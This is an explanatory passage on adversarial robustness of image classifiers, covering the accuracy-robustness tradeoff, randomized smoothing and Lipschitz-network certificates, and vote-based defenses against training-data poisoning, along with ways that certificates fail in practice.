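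Reznik and colleagues got stronger evidence by testing 17 more models from the RobustBench rankings, none of which had been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. More robust models did not agree with people more often. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't apply to ordinary photographs.

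These results are compatible with the models' robust accuracy, which measures performance only on small changes to real photographs. Adversarial training does not directly teach a network how to handle pictures far from its training data. Consistent with this, Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks confidently assign to each class a far more varied set of images than real photographs cover. Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 models and found only a weak overall correlation between robustness under AutoAttack and similarity to human vision.

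### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that for some kinds of data, robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict, however many examples a network trains on. Their model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y in, say, 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Many weak features each equal a tiny multiple of y plus random noise.

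Suppose the class y is either +1 or −1, and a classifier can use one strong feature that gives the right class 95% of the time and 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03y with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The sum of the weak features averages 300y with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 in the wrong direction changes the average of each weak feature to −0.03y, and the sign of the sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still right 95% of the time.

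Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this choice. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The weak features correspond to what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, which real images also contain. But the proof does not establish that a classifier must choose between accuracy and robustness on real images, since they may contain enough robust features for it to do well without the others.

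In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang and colleagues instead blame the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the right answer changes. If a blurred picture is 60% likely to show a cat and a slightly different one 45%, an accurate classifier should change its answer. The invalid images found by Bartoldson and colleagues are an extreme case. But removing them raised the best network's robust accuracy by only about six points, leaving it 17 points below the estimate for people.

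A shortage of data explains another part of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. The artificial images and the diffusion features each raised both. This is compatible with the proof, because a network below the limit can still improve both. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap to the best ordinary network, with a clean accuracy of about 95.2%. At the smaller L2 budget of 0.5, the best robust network has slightly higher clean accuracy than its ordinary counterpart, which reaches 95.34%, but that counterpart is a smaller substitute network.

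People correctly classify an estimated 96.5% of the valid attacked images, but this doesn't prove that high accuracy and robustness can go together. The attacks targeted a neural network, and nobody can yet compute the worst small change for a particular person's vision.

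## Certified robustness

Attacks can only set an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. A certificate proves that no change to a given image within a stated radius alters the classifier's label. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, so no future attack within that radius can push accuracy below it.

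Simple geometry is enough to prove a linear classifier's robustness at a given input. The earlier logistic classifier had weights (2, −1, 3) and gave its input a score of 0.2. Changing the input by an L2 distance of d moves the score by at most d times the length of the weight vector, which is √(4 + 1 + 9), or about 3.74. Therefore, no change shorter than 0.2/3.74, or about 0.053, can flip the label.

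A deep network's decision boundary is complicated. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that determining exactly whether a label can change within a given radius of an input is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. Practical methods are conservative, meaning that they never certify a label that can change within the radius but may fail to certify one that cannot.

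A certified label is stable, but it may still be wrong. If a content filter wrongly flags a harmless picture, that label can have a valid certificate.

### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g, that has certificates. The smoothed classifier g outputs the label that f gives most often when random noise z, with standard deviation σ, changes every input value:

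$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+z)=c\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". An attacker who changes the photograph also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share labelled "cat" cannot fall far.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far it can fall. In the worst case, everything that f does not label "cat" lies behind a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. Along that path the noise follows an ordinary bell curve, and 90% of a bell curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. The boundary is therefore 1.28σ away. When the attacker has moved the image that far, half of the noisy copies lie beyond the boundary and "cat"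 can lose its majority. In general, if p is the probability of the top label, the certified L2 radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A shift of 0.3 would leave at least 75% of the copies labelled "cat".

No formula can guarantee a radius larger than R without further knowledge of f, because some classifier with the same p changes its answer just beyond R. The proof needs no assumptions about f, which can be a network of any size or design.

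A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the L2 length of about 1.74 that results from changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. It guarantees robustness to all L-infinity attacks only up to a size of 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255. To certify a radius of 1.74 with the same noise, f would have to give the same label to all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting L2 guarantees in this way gives state-of-the-art L-infinity certificates from smoothing.

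More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images to reduce this problem. Even so, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

### Sampling, errors and cost

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to count how often that label occurs. It then replaces the observed share with a slightly lower figure that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding p.

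If 90% of the 100,000 copies are labelled "cat", the lower figure is about 89.7% and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. With only 1,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.56. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 with σ = 0.5, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses and argue that reducing it would take far more noisy copies. The need for more copies seems overstated, since in the example, cutting the chance of error to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies still leaves a radius of about 0.63. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly depended on the permitted chance of error.

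The amount of computation is a more serious problem. In 2019, certifying one image on a single graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a direct calculation and report that this reduces the computation nearly tenfold.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computation further. Once the system has chosen a label, their test approves or rejects the input after a single pass through the network. They tune it so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs are approved with a label that an attack has flipped. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for a full certificate that took 1,950 passes.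 The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so the failures could be concentrated in the class an attacker cares about.

A service that needs only the smoothed label can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture, but it returned no label for 12% of ordinary pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause the same failure with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. The top label stays the same but gets just over half the votes, so the user gets no answer.

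### Removing the noise before the vote

Because f can be any classifier, it can include a secondary model that denoises the image. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier. The diffusion model removes the noise from each copy in one step, and the classifier labels the result. One step worked better than many, probably because each extra step adds noise and loses information about the original.

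Certified accuracy comes from a proof about the vote, so better attacks cannot lower it the way they lowered the measured accuracy of the diffusion purifier DiffPure. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

Part of Carlini and colleagues' lead comes from their classifier, which was trained on extra data. They tested 1,000 images. At a radius of 3.0, networks trained specially for smoothing had already reached up to 23.4% certified accuracy. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined diffusion with such networks and reached 53.0% at a radius of 1.5, compared with 38.1% for Carlini and colleagues.

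An L2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness steps to one value, 25 steps to each of 100 values, or 8 steps to each of 1,000 values. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, the change is about two thirds of a step per value.

### Networks with a limited rate of change

Smoothing needs many passes because it uses only the network's answers. A Lipschitz network can certify an image in a single pass, with no random sampling, because its design limits how fast its outputs can change. If Z(x) is the list of logits, the network satisfies

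$$\|Z(x)-Z(x')\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The label changes only when another logit catches up with the largest one. The fastest way to close the gap is to lower the top logit and raise the runner-up by equal amounts. A change of length d then closes the gap by at most √2 × L × d, so the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(2)}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

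where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₂₎ are the two largest logits. For the earlier photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1, L = 1 would give a radius of 2/1.41, or 1.41.

Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, and the simplest way to bound it is to multiply the constants of all the layers. If each of thirty layers can double a change, the bound is about a billion and the certified radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the whole network. Training also has to reward large gaps between the logits, because otherwise the certified radii are valid but close to zero.

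A large gap alone does not make a network robust. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's gap for one CIFAR-10 image fell from 10.2 to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

Smoothing also limits how quickly Φ⁻¹(p) can change. With σ = 0.5, it can fall by at most 1/σ = 2 per unit of distance, so falling from 1.28 to zero takes a distance of at least 0.64, the radius calculated earlier.

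### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, extends this design to networks with up to two billion parameters. An ordinary training step leaves a weight matrix no longer orthogonal, and earlier methods used a lot of computation to prevent or correct this. LipNeXt instead moves each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, using an approximation that is accurate for small steps. Instead of using convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some features to neighbouring positions, an operation that preserves lengths exactly.

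The table gives Hu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. The radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are L2 distances of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
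| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the older AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, and SLL also beats both versions of LipNeXt there, but both older networks have much lower clean accuracy. The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding images from a diffusion model helped, as it does in adversarial training. Still, the largest radius in the table is less than a quarter of 1.74.

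On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. A second version, trained for a radius of 1.0, had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was about eight points higher than that of an earlier Lipschitz network, but well below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019. Smoothing also leads on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and colleagues used it to reach 65.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, while the best LipNeXt reached 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. LipNeXt's main advantages over smoothing are therefore its speed and its freedom from sampling error.

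The ranking of certified methods depends on the distance measure. For L-infinity changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders.

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 87.3% accuracy under attack at an L2 distance of 0.5, about 22 points above the certified accuracy from Carlini and colleagues. Nobody knows how much of this gap comes from undiscovered attacks on the adversarially trained network, and how much comes from proofs that underestimate robustness or certified networks that are less robust.

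### Counting votes against poisoned data

Voting can also protect against poisoning. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into k separate parts and train one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing one example affects only one model. The system outputs the label with the most votes.

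Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 31 votes for "cat" and 12 for "dog". One poisoned example can turn at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 19 by 2. After nine such changes, "cat" still leads 22 to 21. The number of poisoned examples the certificate covers is therefore about half the lead. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

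On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 50 models reached 70.2% clean accuracy. For at least half of the test images, the correct label was certified against adding or removing up to nine training images, only 0.018% of the 50,000 in the training set. With 250 models, each had so little training data that clean accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median certificate fell to five changes.

The guarantees are much larger if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn features from all the images. With 1,000 models, clean accuracy was 89.0% and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to flip its vote. In one CIFAR-10 test, 10 models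 certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 models did under the old assumption. Their main results are for idealised networks of infinite width.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the vote also covers backdoor attacks that depend on poisoned training data. A trigger that fools even cleanly trained models, such as an adversarial patch, would still work.

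### Distances, software and the rest of the system

Most of these certificates cover only small L2 changes, but many attacks make larger ones. A patch changes a few pixels completely, and rotating an object can change nearly all of them. The changes of 16/255 used against commercial vision-language models have an L2 length of up to about 24 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, far beyond any radius in the ImageNet table. Researchers can certify other kinds of change, such as a limited number of text edits, but each kind needs its own proof.

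A certificate is no evidence that a picture is genuine, because an attacker who exceeds the certified radius may get a certificate for the wrong label. If the altered picture lies deep inside the region that the network labels "dog", the system correctly certifies that small further changes will not alter that label.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) presents a simple classifier for which rounding produces false certificates, and a corrected method. Brau and colleagues describe errors that other researchers found in the software for a Lipschitz network. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common method for calculating a layer's Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value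 from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large.

A certificate covers only the calculation that its proof describes. If a service shrinks each picture before classifying it, a radius proved for the small picture does not automatically apply to the file the user uploads. Similarly, a certified traffic-sign classifier does not protect the separate detector that finds the sign first. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), which demonstrated attacks based on rounding errors, reported that no certified system was known to be in actual use.
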